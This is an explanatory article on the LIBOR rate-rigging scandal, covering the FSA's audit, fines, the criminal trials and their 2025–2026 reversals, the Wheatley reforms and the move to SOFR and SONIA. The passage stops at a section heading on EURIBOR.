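When Barclays settled in June 2012, it disclosed 13 occasions on which it had talked to the FSA about LIBOR. The FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, asked the regulator's internal auditors to find out what else its staff had known. They searched 17 million documents and emails from January 2007 to May 2009 for the letters "IBOR", which gave them about 97,000 to read. They also interviewed 20 current and former employees.

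The auditors found 74 sets of communications that referred to lowballing or could be read as referring to it. Thirty came from firms and 18 were market updates from the Bank of England. The rest included internal FSA notes, press articles and exchanges with other authorities. The auditors judged that 26 of the 74 referred to lowballing directly, most of them from April to June 2008.

The FSA's staff had a plausible innocent explanation for most of these messages. Lenders had begun to charge weak banks much more than strong ones. If the panel banks could borrow at 5.10% and a weaker bank had to pay 5.40%, LIBOR would look 30 basis points too low to the weaker bank even if every submission was honest. In an article that senior FSA managers received, Gyntelberg and Wooldridge found no sign of manipulation, and in October 2008 the International Monetary Fund still considered dollar LIBOR an accurate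 measure of a typical creditworthy bank's borrowing costs. The FSA's auditors accepted that the market would have been in disarray even without lowballing, but they criticized the staff for assuming that the disarray was the whole explanation.

The FSA also handled its information badly. Many warnings were single remarks in long updates sent to dozens of people, with no indication of who should act on them. Supervisors often kept what banks told them within their own teams, and nobody told the FSA's board about possible lowballing. In October 2007, the team supervising Barclays had only four staff and half of a manager's time, and they were trying to establish whether the bank had enough cash to survive.

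When the Wall Street Journal named five banks whose submissions seemed too low, the FSA's staff looked for mistakes in the newspaper's method. They found some and drafted a note about them for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, but apparently never sent it. The auditors thought the staff should have spent more time checking whether the newspaper was right.

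The CFTC was the first to pursue individual banks. It had authority over Chicago futures contracts that used LIBOR and could investigate false reports affecting them. It contacted the FSA in April 2008 and again in June. In September it asked the BBA for information, but the BBA preferred to answer through the FSA, and the reply did not arrive until February 2009. The auditors found no sign that the FSA had been considering its own inquiries into banks before the CFTC contacted it in June. They thought that acting sooner might have ended the investigations several months earlier.

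The audit probably missed some warnings. The auditors searched the FSA's own files but could not find several of the emails that Barclays had disclosed, and staff had not kept detailed notes of many calls. The auditors also found nothing about traders manipulating LIBOR for profit. In the Financial Services Authority's *FSA publishes its Internal Audit Report*, Turner said that every authority had discovered the traders' requests only as a by-product of investigating lowballing. The regulator added that putting a supervisor in every dealing room would have been impractical.

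### When exposing a lie might start a bank run

During a panic, an agency responsible for financial stability has a reason to leave false submissions alone. Suppose it learns that a bank submitting 4.50% is really paying 5%. If it orders the bank to submit its true rate, the submission will stand out by 50 basis points, lenders may lose confidence in the bank, and the government may have another bank to rescue. The agency could order the whole panel to correct its submissions on the same day, so that no bank stood out. But then LIBOR would jump, borrowers would pay more, and the public would learn that the banks had been lying. If the agency does nothing, the losses fall on lenders and investors who may never notice them.

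The FSA used an argument of this kind at least once. In November 2008, the Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's competition authority, said it was considering looking into LIBOR and asked whether the FSA knew of any complaints about how banks set the rate. The FSA mentioned only a bank that had failed to pass on an interest rate cut to customers, and left out the April complaint from the bank outside the panel. In January 2009, the FSA's chief executive wrote that he would not encourage an investigation at that time. He cited the BBA's reforms, but his more important reason was that announcing an investigation might affect financial stability, because markets used the gap between LIBOR and expected overnight rates as a key indicator of banks' funding costs.

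The FSA was already helping the CFTC investigate the same benchmark, and the auditors acknowledged that the letter could seem inconsistent with this. They asked whether staff had deliberately ignored lowballing for the sake of stability. Managers said staff had not, and the auditors had little other evidence.

The help for the CFTC and the pressure on the BBA are hard to reconcile with a deliberate cover-up. For most of the period, the FSA's staff had not decided whether lowballing was happening, so they had nothing definite to hide. But the letter shows that concern for stability affected at least one decision, and that concern may also have discouraged people from asking questions in cases that left no written record.

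### The fines, and whether they worked

The first fine came in June 2012, more than four years after the Wall Street Journal's article. The FSA would have fined Barclays £85 million, but reduced this to £59.5 million because the bank settled early. Barclays paid American authorities another $360 million. UBS paid about $1.5 billion to authorities in several countries later that year, and Deutsche Bank paid $2.5 billion to American and British authorities in 2015. By 2016, fines and settlements with authorities came to roughly $9 billion, although totals vary depending on the benchmarks and cases included. Prosecutors also brought criminal charges against traders and submitters. Britain made LIBOR submission a regulated activity in April 2013.

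*Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement* (Gandhi, Golez, Jackwerth and Plazzi, 2019) tested whether enforcement changed banks' behaviour, using LIBOR submissions from 2001 to 2012. Banks do not publish their exposure to LIBOR, so the study inferred it from how each bank's share price responded to changes in the rate. A bank whose shares tended to rise with LIBOR probably stood to gain from a higher rate, so if it was manipulating LIBOR for profit, it should have submitted higher figures.

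The submissions fitted this pattern, most clearly at the banks that regulators later punished. Gandhi and his co-authors also found weaker evidence that banks were trying to look creditworthy. Both patterns disappeared after the investigations intensified in 2010, including at banks that regulators never punished. The researchers concluded that the threat of large fines and damaged reputations had deterred manipulation.

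The timing supports them, but other things also changed around 2010. Markets were calmer than in 2008, and short-term interest rates were close to zero, which left less room to misreport. Barclays introduced its first controls between December 2009 and June 2010, though the investigations may have prompted them. Share prices are also a rough guide to what a trading desk wanted on a given morning.

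The CFTC's investigation alone did not stop misreporting at Barclays. Compliance there already knew about the inquiry when managers ordered lower submissions in October 2008. The lowballing that Société Générale admitted began later, in May 2010. In April 2011, a trader at another firm asked a Barclays trader for a high three-month EURIBOR submission, and the Barclays trader responded positively and did not report the request.

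## When did a submission count as a lie in court?

The Financial Services Authority did not have to prove that any particular figure was false to fine Barclays for letting traders influence its submissions. English prosecutors charged individual traders and submitters with agreeing to submit false figures, so they had to say what made a figure false. This was hard because each LIBOR submission was an opinion, and several figures could be reasonable.

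Suppose a submitter believes his bank could borrow three-month dollars at between 4.28% and 4.31%, and has no reason to prefer any figure in that range. A derivatives trader at the bank will make money if LIBOR rises, so the submitter chooses 4.31% to help him. He could have defended the same figure as an estimate of the bank's borrowing costs even if the trader had no stake in LIBOR.

For ten years, English courts held that a rate submission influenced by the bank's trading interests could not be genuine. The UK Supreme Court overturned that rule in July 2025, and by 9 October 2026 judges had quashed eight of the nine convictions in the English LIBOR and EURIBOR cases.

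### The case against Tom Hayes

The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major frauds in England, began its criminal investigation in 2012. It first prosecuted Tom Hayes, who had traded yen derivatives in Tokyo for UBS and then Citigroup. American authorities had also charged him. Facing possible extradition, he agreed to cooperate with the SFO and plead guilty, and gave many hours of interviews. He then withdrew from the agreement and stood trial. In August 2015 a jury convicted him on eight counts of conspiracy to defraud, and the judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison, which the Court of Appeal reduced to 11.

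Britain had no specific offence of misreporting a benchmark when Hayes was trading, so prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to defraud, a broad common-law offence. The Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms, once called this offence an "indefensible anomaly". Prosecutors must prove that two or more people agreed to cause somebody a loss by dishonest means. In Hayes's case, the people who stood to lose were on the other side of his trades, and the dishonest means were "false or misleading" submissions.

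The SFO called the submissions false on two grounds: Hayes and the others had intended them to benefit his trading, and they had disregarded the proper basis for a submission, which was the BBA's question about the bank's borrowing cost. In an early explanation of the charge, the SFO said each submission purported to be free of any trading influence. On that view, a submitter who gave any weight to a trader's position was misrepresenting the figure.

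Hayes admitted asking for high or low submissions, but denied asking anyone to submit a rate they didn't believe in. He told investigators that cash might trade from 1.21% to 1.25% over a morning and that each of those rates was a valid answer. If a submitter was choosing between 1.23% and 1.24%, Hayes wanted him to choose whichever suited the trades. He said it would have been wrong to ask for 4%.

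The trial judge, Mr Justice Cooke, told the jury that the courts had already decided, as a matter of law, that a submitter who took any account of the bank's commercial interests had not made a genuine assessment of its borrowing rate. That rule applied even if he submitted the same figure he would have chosen anyway.

Hayes had never disputed that he asked for submissions to suit his trades. After this direction, the only real question left for the jury was whether he had acted dishonestly. The judge, Cooke, also repeatedly described a proper submission as an "honest assessment", which made it easy to think that anyone who procured an improper one must be dishonest. Hayes's lawyers had seen the directions in draft and asked for extensive changes, but Cooke accepted only one trivial change.

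Judges gave similar directions in later trials, but juries often acquitted. In January 2016 a jury cleared six brokers whom the SFO had accused of conspiring with Hayes. The first jury to try Carlo Palombo, a Barclays trader charged over EURIBOR, could not reach a verdict, and the second convicted him by ten votes to two. The SFO prosecuted 20 people in total. Two pleaded guilty, and juries convicted seven and acquitted eleven.

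### An American court asks what the bank could have paid

In 2018, a US jury convicted two former Deutsche Bank traders, Matthew Connolly and Gavin Black, of fraud. The evidence included the November 2005 request after which the bank's submitter raised a one-month figure by half a basis point. In *United States v Connolly and Black* (2022), the Second Circuit appeals court reversed the convictions.

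The prosecutors argued that the LIBOR question had only one correct answer, the lowest rate at which the bank could borrow. "There's no range," one of them told the jury. The appeal judges found that the trial evidence contradicted this, because it showed that a bank could have submitted various rates on a given day and no one could have proved them false.

The court then examined the word "could" in the BBA's question. A submission was true if Deutsche Bank could have asked for a loan at that rate, received an offer and accepted it, whatever the submitter's motive. The prosecutors had produced no evidence that the bank could not have borrowed at the rates its traders requested, so the court entered judgments of acquittal.

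Under this test, the submitter's beliefs do not matter. Even though Connolly's colleague had raised his submission as a favour, prosecutors still had to prove that the bank could not have borrowed at that rate.

The UK Supreme Court later pointed out that, taken literally, this test would never make an inflated submission false. A bank that can borrow at 4.29% can always find a lender at 6%. To show that a low submission was false, prosecutors would have to prove that no lender would have accepted that rate, often on a morning when nobody was offering to lend.

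In a law firm's analysis, *UK Supreme Court Quashes LIBOR And EURIBOR Convictions*, Cogman (2025) describes the American ruling more narrowly, as protecting any rate within the range the bank could legitimately have submitted. That reading would not protect the 6% submission, but a court would still have to decide which rates were legitimate.

The American authorities dropped their remaining charges against Hayes because of the decision, which also revived his case in England. In December 2021, the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), an independent body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice, had provisionally decided that it had no grounds to send his conviction back to the Court of Appeal. It changed its mind after the American ruling, and in 2023 it referred both Hayes's and Palombo's convictions to the court.

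### Did submitters have to choose the cheapest rate?

The Court of Appeal dismissed both appeals in March 2024. It adopted something close to the theory the American judges had rejected. The court reasoned that a bank receiving offers ranging from 2.50% to 2.53% would take the one at 2.50%, so submitting 2.53% would be absurd.

Lord Leggatt, who wrote the UK Supreme Court's judgment, accepted the example but thought it had little to do with how LIBOR worked. A submitter usually had no offers to choose from and might honestly conclude only that lenders would have asked for between 2.50% and 2.53%. If he then submitted 2.50%, he would be assuming that his bank would always get the best rate he could imagine, which Lord Leggatt called "irrational optimism".

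The Court of Appeal also refused to reconsider Cooke's directions to the jury, partly because it had already treated the argument as unsound in five earlier decisions. But it certified that the case raised a point of law of general public importance, and the Supreme Court could not have heard the appeals without that certificate.

### A submission as a statement of opinion

Lord Leggatt reasoned that a submitter who sent in 4.29% was representing to those who relied on it that 4.29% was his opinion of the bank's borrowing rate, since that rate was usually a matter of judgement. If he did not hold that opinion, the submission was false, even if the bank could in fact have borrowed at 4.29%. Hayes's lawyers accepted this and did not ask the court to follow the American test.

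A person's belief is a question of fact, which the jury decides in a criminal trial. Cooke had instead treated the meaning of the LIBOR definition as a question of law, as a judge does when deciding what obligations a contract creates. But the prosecutors had expressly said they were not claiming that the definition created legal duties. The relevant issue was how Hayes and the submitters had understood the BBA's question.

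Lord Leggatt compared this with *R v Adams*, a case from the early 1990s about a car hire form. The form asked in a single question whether the customer had any recent motoring convictions, had ever been disqualified from driving, or was facing prosecution. Adams ticked "No", although he had once been disqualified. The trial judge ruled on what the form meant. The Court of Appeal held that the judge should have left this to the jury, because it was part of deciding whether Adams had made a false statement.

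A submitter who wants to help a trader has a reason to misstate his opinion, and a jury might well infer from this motive that he did. But the motive doesn't prove it, and a judge can't order the jury to draw the inference. Lord Leggatt imagined a submitter whose best estimate is 2.53%, who then considers what would suit the bank's trading and still submits 2.53%. He found it hard to see why this figure should be false, though under Cooke's directions it could not have been genuine.

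The table applies the three approaches to invented submissions. In every row, the submitter has considered what would profit the bank's traders, and the last column assumes that the jury is sure of what he believed.

| Submitter's belief | Submission | Directions at Hayes's trial | *Connolly and Black* | UK Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.29% is the best estimate | 4.29% | Not genuine | Not false | Hard to see as false |
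| Any rate from 4.28% to 4.31% is equally likely | 4.31% | Not genuine | Not false | Not false |
| The rate is 4.29% | 4.31% | Not genuine | Not false if the bank could have borrowed at 4.31% | False |
| The rate is 4.29% | 6.00% | Not genuine | Not false, on a literal reading | False |
| The rate is 4.29% | 4.00% | Not genuine | False only if nobody would have lent at 4.00% | False |

In both the second and third rows, a trader asks for a high rate and the bank submits 4.31%. To tell them apart, a jury needs evidence of what the submitter thought before he received the request, which sometimes exists. In March 2006, a Barclays submitter told a trader that he was going for 90 although he should be posting 91, which came close to admitting that he was misreporting his opinion. He might have replied that both figures were within the range and that he had only meant 91 was his usual choice.

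Many real cases would fall between the two rows, because a submitter who thinks in terms of a range may still favour one figure within it. If he considers 4.29% most likely and 4.31% merely possible, it is less clear that he can offer 4.31% as his opinion. Hayes's defence was clearest for rates that the submitter regarded as equally good. On Lord Leggatt's reasoning, a jury would have to decide whether the submitter really regarded them as equal.

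The court found "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted either man. In Hayes's case, much of it came from his own interviews. But the judges could not say that a jury would have been bound to convict him if it had been free to consider his defence, so they unanimously quashed his convictions.

### The EURIBOR version

Palombo's case differed because both sides agreed that EURIBOR's rules were a contract, governed by Belgian law, between each panel bank and the bodies that ran the benchmark. The UK Supreme Court thought the directions at his trial less objectionable than Cooke's, but the trial judge had still treated a question of fact as one of law. That mistake, together with other errors and ambiguities, made Palombo's conviction unsafe too.

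His lawyers had collected statements from several people who designed EURIBOR. Nikolaus Bömcke, the main author of its rules, said that on many days he would expect several rates to be equally correct. A bank could choose the one that suited its commercial interests, as long as a prime bank could have lent to another at that rate. The designers had thought the subjective views of 64 banks would balance out.

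This is useful evidence of what a EURIBOR submitter might honestly have believed was allowed. But a benchmark designed this way depends on the banks having different interests, and Barclays' euro traders had asked other panel banks for help in order to align those interests.

### Eight of nine convictions

After the Supreme Court's ruling, the SFO decided that seeking a retrial of Hayes or Palombo was not in the public interest, according to The Independent's *Traders found guilty of rigging interest rates have convictions quashed*. In August 2025, five other former Barclays employees asked the CCRC to review their convictions, and it referred all five to the Court of Appeal in 2026. The CCRC (2026) said it had found nothing to distinguish these cases from those of Hayes and Palombo. The five's lawyers argued that the juries had heard almost identical directions. The SFO did not oppose the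 appeals, as ABC News' *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed* (2026) reports, and the court allowed them on 7 October 2026.

Two days later the court quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader. The convictions now stand as follows:

| Person | Bank and benchmark | Prison sentence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Hayes | UBS and Citigroup, yen LIBOR | 14 years, reduced to 11 | Quashed 23 July 2025 |
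| Carlo Palombo | Barclays, EURIBOR | 4 years | Quashed 23 July 2025 |
| Jay Merchant, Jonathan Mathew, Alex Pabon | Barclays, dollar LIBOR | From 2 to 6½ years | Quashed 7 October 2026 |
| Philippe Moryoussef | Barclays, EURIBOR | 8 years | Quashed 7 October 2026 |
| Colin Bermingham | Barclays, EURIBOR | 5 years | Quashed 7 October 2026 |
| Christian Bittar | Deutsche Bank, EURIBOR | 5 years 4 months, after a guilty plea | Quashed 9 October 2026 |
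| A former Barclays employee | Barclays, dollar LIBOR | Guilty plea | Not overturned |

Bittar's appeal was harder to win because he had pleaded guilty in 2018, so no judge had misdirected a jury in his case. The SFO opposed the appeal. Arab News reports that he is the first person to overturn a conviction for manipulating either benchmark after pleading guilty. He argued that he had pleaded on the wrong legal basis (Harris-Davison, 2026, *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned*). By 2018 the Court of Appeal had repeatedly approved the rule that a submission was not genuine if it took any account of trading advantage, so a trader who admitted making requests would have had little reason to think the range defence could succeed.

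It is not yet clear whether the court accepted this argument. Lord Justice Edis told the hearing that the judges would give their reasons "at a later date". Those reasons could matter to the one person whose conviction remains, because he too pleaded guilty.

### What the reversals left in place

None of these rulings overturned the regulators' findings against the banks. Those findings concerned the banks' standards of conduct and their controls, and did not depend on a judge's directions to a jury. The UK Supreme Court also agreed with the earlier ruling that the LIBOR definition did not allow a bank to consider its own commercial advantage, a reading Lord Leggatt called "unimpeachable". A submitter who chose the most profitable rate from a range of honest estimates could therefore have broken the BBA's rules without telling a criminal lie.

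The English trials were about trading positions and settled little about lowballing. Some lowballed submissions would have been easier to prove false. For example, the Barclays submitter who complained to his manager in December 2007 was reporting a lower rate than he was paying, rather than choosing between figures he thought equally good.

Conspiracy to defraud would have been an awkward charge against managers who ordered low submissions to protect their bank's reputation. Prosecutors would have had to prove that the managers intended to cause somebody a loss, or at least realized that somebody would lose.

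### The offence created in 2012

Parliament created a more suitable offence in section 91 of the Financial Services Act 2012. A person commits it by making a false or misleading statement in the course of arrangements for setting a relevant benchmark, intending the recipient to use the statement in setting it. The person must know that the statement is false or misleading, or be reckless as to whether it is. The offence did not exist when Hayes and Palombo were trading, so the SFO could not charge them with it.

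Prosecutors using section 91(1) do not have to prove an agreement, so they can charge a submitter who acted alone. They also do not have to prove that he meant to cause anyone a loss. A submitter who knowingly reported a low rate to make his bank look healthy could be guilty even if the bank had no derivatives tied to the benchmark.

Recklessness extends the offence to people who avoid finding out whether a figure is true. In English criminal law, it generally means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it. For example, a submitter might rely on a broker's prediction of LIBOR while suspecting that the broker is skewing it to help a client. If he passes the figure on as his own estimate without checking, a jury could find him reckless even if he does not know that it is false.

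Section 91(1) does not remove the difficulty about ranges, because prosecutors must still prove that the statement was false or misleading. A submitter who sincerely thinks 4.28% and 4.31% equally good does not state a false opinion by choosing 4.31%. Prosecutors might still argue that the choice is misleading. Lord Leggatt said that the honesty of an answer depends partly on how the person giving it expects others to understand it, and a submitter may know that everyone assumes his figure has nothing to do with the bank's trades. The Supreme Court did not need to decide whether that would be enough under the new offence.

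## Did supervised submissions and transaction data repair the benchmark?

Parliament's new offence made a false submission easier to punish, but submitters still had few real loans on which to base their figures. Regulators at first kept the panel, but supervised it closely and told banks to rely on trades wherever they could. When trades proved too scarce, regulators pushed the dollar and sterling markets onto benchmarks that don't require estimates from banks.

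### The Wheatley reforms

Martin Wheatley concluded in his 2012 review for HM Treasury that LIBOR was worth keeping. He argued that replacing it quickly could destabilize markets and set off lawsuits between parties to existing contracts. The scandal had not noticeably reduced the use of LIBOR, and most firms that answered his consultation wanted it to continue in some form. He proposed a ten-point plan to repair it, and HM Treasury announced that the government accepted his recommendations in full.

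The BBA lobbied for the banks whose submissions it was supposed to police, so Wheatley wanted an independent administrator to replace it. He preferred a private organization to a public body because he thought it would adapt the rate more readily to users' needs. An oversight committee that included LIBOR's users would help the administrator scrutinize submissions and refer suspicious ones to the regulator. The regulator would stay off the committee because it would have to supervise the committee's work.

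Some of his measures addressed the signalling motive, some the exposure motive, and some both:

| Measure | Motive it addressed |
|---|---|
| An independent administrator that compares submissions with trades | Both |
| Submitters who need the regulator's approval and answer to it personally | Both |
| Records of the bank's own borrowing, with outside audits | Both |
| Physical separation of submitters from derivatives traders | Exposure |
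| Records of how much the bank's trading books gain or lose when LIBOR moves | Exposure |
| A three-month delay in publishing each bank's submission | Mainly signalling |
| Fewer currencies and loan lengths | Neither directly, but it removed rates that were mostly guesswork |

Investigators and economists had only been able to infer banks' exposures. Under Wheatley's plan, an auditor could use trading-book records to compare a bank's exposure with its submission for the same day. Outside auditors would visit six months after the new code of conduct took effect and then every two or three years.

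Wheatley recommended dropping five currencies and at least six of the fifteen loan lengths, which could have reduced the 150 daily rates to as few as 20. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *The Future of LIBOR*, LIBOR covered five currencies and seven loan lengths by 2017, which left 35 rates. The thinly traded seven-month rate was among those dropped.

Regulators in other countries wanted similar standards for all important benchmarks. In 2013 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's market regulators, published them as *Principles for Financial Benchmarks*. The 19 principles cover matters such as governance, conflicts of interest and the quality of the method. They call for a benchmark to be anchored in real trades from an active market, but IOSCO explained that a particular day's figure need not come solely, or even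 mostly, from trades. A legal commentary, FindKnowDo's *IOSCO's Final Report on Principles for Financial Benchmarks (with Lofchie Comment)*, remarks that the CFTC's chairman, Gary Gensler, declared victory anyway. The compromise allowed banks to continue using judgement in their LIBOR submissions, provided that they looked for trades first.

### Hiding submissions for three months

Wheatley concluded that publishing every bank's submission each day did more harm than good. It encouraged lowballing and helped anyone trying to move the rate. Because submissions usually change little from day to day, a trader who knew yesterday's figures could estimate how far a false submission would move LIBOR today.

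From July 2013, outsiders had to wait three months to see each bank's submissions. The administrator and the regulator still saw them immediately. If the delay had been in force in September 2007, Bloomberg's Mark Gilbert could not have asked that month why Barclays' submissions were the highest on the panel, and Barclays' managers would have had much less reason to lower them.

But the delay also weakened outside scrutiny, the check that had worked best. If the delay had been in place in 2008, the Wall Street Journal could have compared the price of default insurance only with submissions at least three months old. The reform therefore relied on supervisors to notice problems that journalists and economists could no longer see in time. It also did nothing to stop submitters from telling brokers or other banks what they planned to report.

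### Trades first, judgement last

Wheatley wanted banks to start using trade data immediately, without waiting for the new administrator. He ranked the evidence they should use, closely following promises that the CFTC had required from Barclays in its settlement. Submitters would give most weight to their own bank's trades, starting with unsecured loans from other banks, then to trades between other parties, and then to quotes that others had offered the bank. They would use judgement on days when the bank had no relevant trades.

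ICE Benchmark Administration later turned this into a stricter procedure with three levels, which the panel banks had adopted by the spring of 2019:

1. If the bank had borrowed enough at the relevant loan length, it submitted the average rate on those loans, weighted by size. Loans from companies and investment funds now counted as well as loans from banks.
2. If it had not, it derived a rate from its own earlier trades, adjusted for market movements since then, or from its trades at neighbouring loan lengths.
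3. If it could do neither, it used expert judgement, following a method it had agreed with the administrator in advance.

Suppose a bank has borrowed $20 million for three months at 2.41% and $60 million at 2.44%. Its submission is the volume-weighted average, 2.4325%, whatever its traders or press office would prefer. This solves the problem that defeated prosecutors in the Hayes case, because the submitter no longer has a range of rates to choose from, although submitters at the third level still do.

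A benchmark based on trades can also mislead when nobody is dishonest. Duffie and Stein describe a pilot version of LIBOR that used only trades. For each bank without a loan that day, it used the rate on the bank's most recent loan, with less weight the older it was. The results followed the published one-month and three-month rates fairly closely between 2011 and early 2014, but the six-month rate less closely. One reason was that, when markets are under strain, only the strongest banks find it worthwhile to borrow for six months. The weaker banks' higher costs are then missing from the data, so a trade-based LIBOR could have understated borrowing costs in a crisis, just as the lowballing banks did.

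### Too few trades to measure

The pilot also showed how little borrowing there was to measure. Its data covered commercial paper and certificates of deposit (tradable receipts for large deposits), and came from a unit of JP Morgan that saw about 40–45% of the market. These are the figures for 2013:

| Loan length | Average trades a day | Average number of banks borrowing | Average daily volume | Trades on the quietest day |
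|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight | 511 | 16 | $22.3 billion | 187 |
| One month | 18 | 6 | $0.7 billion | 1 |
| Three months | 25 | 8 | $1.0 billion | 1 |
| Six months | 13 | 6 | $0.5 billion | 1 |

Even if the whole market was more than twice as large, some banks on a panel of sixteen or more might have had no three-month loan to report on a given morning.

In his 2017 speech *The future of LIBOR*, Andrew Bailey, then chief executive of the FCA, gave what he called an extreme example. About a dozen banks submitted a rate every business day for one combination of currency and loan length, but together they made only fifteen trades in all of 2016 that might have qualified to support a submission. A dozen banks make roughly 3,000 submissions a year, so same-day trades could have supported at most one in 200. Bailey gave no figure for LIBOR as a whole, but he said banks were basing many of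 their submissions on judgement.

He praised the reforms and blamed neither the banks nor the administrator for the shortage of trades. Banks were no longer borrowing much from one another at terms of three, six or twelve months. Without an active market, he asked, "how can even the best run benchmark measure it?" He also thought judgements were easier to manipulate than real prices, and had doubts about how LIBOR would respond if markets came under stress again.

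Many banks worried about making regulated submissions with little evidence to support them, and wanted to stop. Bailey said that he and his predecessors at the FCA had spent a lot of time persuading banks to stay, because if one left, others might follow. The FCA could force banks to submit, but not indefinitely.

Bailey had no evidence of further wrongdoing, which partly supports the view that supervision had improved banks' conduct. But it's hard to credit Wheatley's measures with the whole improvement, because the signs of manipulation that Gandhi and his co-authors measured had disappeared after 2010, well before Britain regulated LIBOR in 2013. The reformed panel had also not yet faced a crisis like that of autumn 2008.

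### The case for a deeper market

Duffie and Stein had argued in 2015 that better rules for LIBOR would not be enough. In the trades that the pilot recorded, banks borrowed about $1 billion for three months on a typical day. Traders agreed about $1.15 trillion of new derivatives each day, roughly a thousand times as much, and outstanding swaps that used three-month dollar LIBOR had a notional value of around $100 trillion. A trader with a large enough derivatives position could profit from moving the smaller borrowing market, through either a false submission or a real loan at an odd price.

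Most people trading these derivatives did not need LIBOR in particular. They wanted to bet on the general level of interest rates or protect themselves against changes in it, and the part of LIBOR that reflected banks' credit risk was a slight nuisance. They used LIBOR because everyone else did, and a contract that many people trade is cheaper to buy and sell. No trader wanted to be the first to switch to another rate, even if all of them would have been better off switching together.

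Duffie and Stein therefore proposed two benchmarks. Banks that wanted their loan rates to match their own cost of funds would use an improved LIBOR based on trades. Most derivatives would switch to a nearly risk-free rate based on a heavily traded market. Of the four kinds of rate they considered, those set directly by the Federal Reserve were impossible to manipulate but might not move with the market. Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government, were a good candidate, although their rates drop when frightened investors rush to buy them. Swaps on the overnight rate avoided that problem, but a 2010 sample had found only 31 trades a day.

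That left repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a borrower sells government bonds for cash and promises to buy them back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price, with the difference serving as interest. The lender holds the bonds in the meantime, so the borrower's risk of failing hardly matters. In 2014, the part of this market that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported on financed about $590 billion of Treasury securities a day.

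### How SOFR and SONIA work

In June 2017, a committee of American market participants chose a broad Treasury repo rate to replace dollar LIBOR. The New York Fed has published it since April 2018 as the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR). Each morning, the bank collects data on the previous day's overnight Treasury repos. It removes some of the lowest-rate loans in one part of the market, where lenders often accept less interest to obtain a particular bond. It then ranks the remaining loans by interest rate and takes the rate at the midpoint of their total dollar volume.

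British market participants chose the Sterling Overnight Index Average (SONIA), which the Bank of England reformed in 2018, to replace sterling LIBOR. SONIA measures the interest rate banks pay to borrow sterling overnight without collateral from other banks and large investors. The Bank of England collects data on every eligible loan of at least £25 million, discards the quarter of lending by value with the lowest rates and the quarter with the highest, and averages the remaining rates, weighted by loan size. LIBOR was also a trimmed mean, but it averaged banks' estimates of their borrowing rates instead of the rates on actual loans.

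Here is an invented day's trading, with both calculations applied to the same loans:

| Interest rate | Amount lent | Amount that counts in a SONIA-style average |
|---|---|---|
| 4.30% | 100 billion | 0 |
| 4.32% | 250 billion | 150 billion |
| 4.33% | 300 billion | 250 billion |
| 4.40% | 150 billion | 0 |

The total is 800 billion. Counting up from the lowest rate, we reach the halfway point of 400 billion in the third row, so a SOFR-style median is 4.33%. A SONIA-style average drops 200 billion at each end and comes to about 4.326%.

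SOFR's daily volume was above $2 trillion in 2025, and SONIA's has usually been above £50 billion in recent years. Moving SOFR would be very expensive. If someone added $20 billion of repos at very high rates to a $2 trillion market, the midpoint would shift by only $10 billion's worth of loans, and the rate there would probably change little, if at all.

Because both rates are for one day, a three-month contract needs some way of combining them. Most derivatives compound the daily rates over the period:

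$$\text{interest} = \left(1+\frac{r_1}{360}\right)\left(1+\frac{r_2}{360}\right)\cdots\left(1+\frac{r_n}{360}\right)-1$$

Here $r_1$ to $r_n$ are the successive daily rates, and Friday's rate also applies to the weekend. (Sterling contracts divide by 365.) Using many daily rates adds a second layer of protection. On a $1 billion swap, moving three-month LIBOR by one basis point on the reset date was worth $25,000, while moving SOFR by one basis point on one of 90 days is worth about $280.

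Averaging SOFR over the interest period also smooths out genuine shocks. On 17 September 2019, cash ran short in the repo market and SOFR jumped from 2.43% to 5.25%, but that added only about three basis points to a 90-day average. The drawback is that a borrower doesn't know what it owes until the period is nearly over, whereas with LIBOR it knew at the start. Many business loans therefore use a forward-looking version, Term SOFR, which the exchange company CME calculates from the prices of SOFR futures.

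### The end of LIBOR

Choosing replacement rates did not make anyone use them. Bailey pointed to Switzerland, where everyone had known for some time that a benchmark called TOIS would not survive, but serious work on replacing it began only once it had a closing date. He therefore announced a closing date for LIBOR, with the FCA asking the panel banks to keep submitting voluntarily until the end of 2021 and saying it would not persuade or compel them after that.

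The sterling, yen, euro and Swiss franc panels and two of the less used dollar rates ended on schedule. The panel for the other dollar rates continued until 30 June 2023 to give older contracts more time to expire.

Some contracts still referred to LIBOR and were very hard to amend, for instance because a bond had thousands of holders who would all have had to agree. For these, the FCA required ICE Benchmark Administration to publish a "synthetic" LIBOR, which used the old name and needed no banks. The three-month dollar version was

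$$\text{Term SOFR} + 0.26161\%$$

The fixed spread in the synthetic dollar formula was the median gap between three-month LIBOR and compounded SOFR over the five years to March 2021. Bailey had suggested this kind of formula in 2017. Synthetic yen rates stopped at the end of 2022, and the last sterling rate stopped in March 2024. LIBOR ended when the last three dollar rates were published on 30 September 2024.

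### What the new rates leave out

SOFR doesn't measure how risky banks are. During the financial crisis, LIBOR rose by several percentage points while Treasury rates fell. Suppose a bank lends $10 million at SOFR plus 2% and funds the loan by borrowing at SOFR plus 0.2%, earning $180,000 a year. If a panic raises its borrowing cost to SOFR plus 1.7%, it earns only $30,000. A loan at LIBOR plus 2% would have passed much of the increase on to the borrower. SONIA does include the risk of lending to a bank without collateral, but only overnight, so it would reveal little about whether lenders trusted banks to repay three-month loans.

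Bailey was not sure the old arrangement deserved protecting. He found it hard to see why a company or a homeowner should pay more because banks had become less creditworthy. Banks were also raising less of their money through the loans LIBOR measured, so the rate was becoming a poorer guide to their borrowing costs.

Still, Duffie and Stein had wanted a reformed LIBOR to survive for lenders that did need it, and in dollars it didn't. Bloomberg tried to replace it with BSBY, an index based on banks' unsecured borrowing that therefore included their credit risk. BSBY depended on the same thin market, and Bloomberg stopped publishing it in November 2024. Markets also could no longer use the spread between LIBOR and expected overnight rates to gauge banks' funding costs, and a secured overnight rate can't replace that spread.

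### EURIBOR keeps its panel

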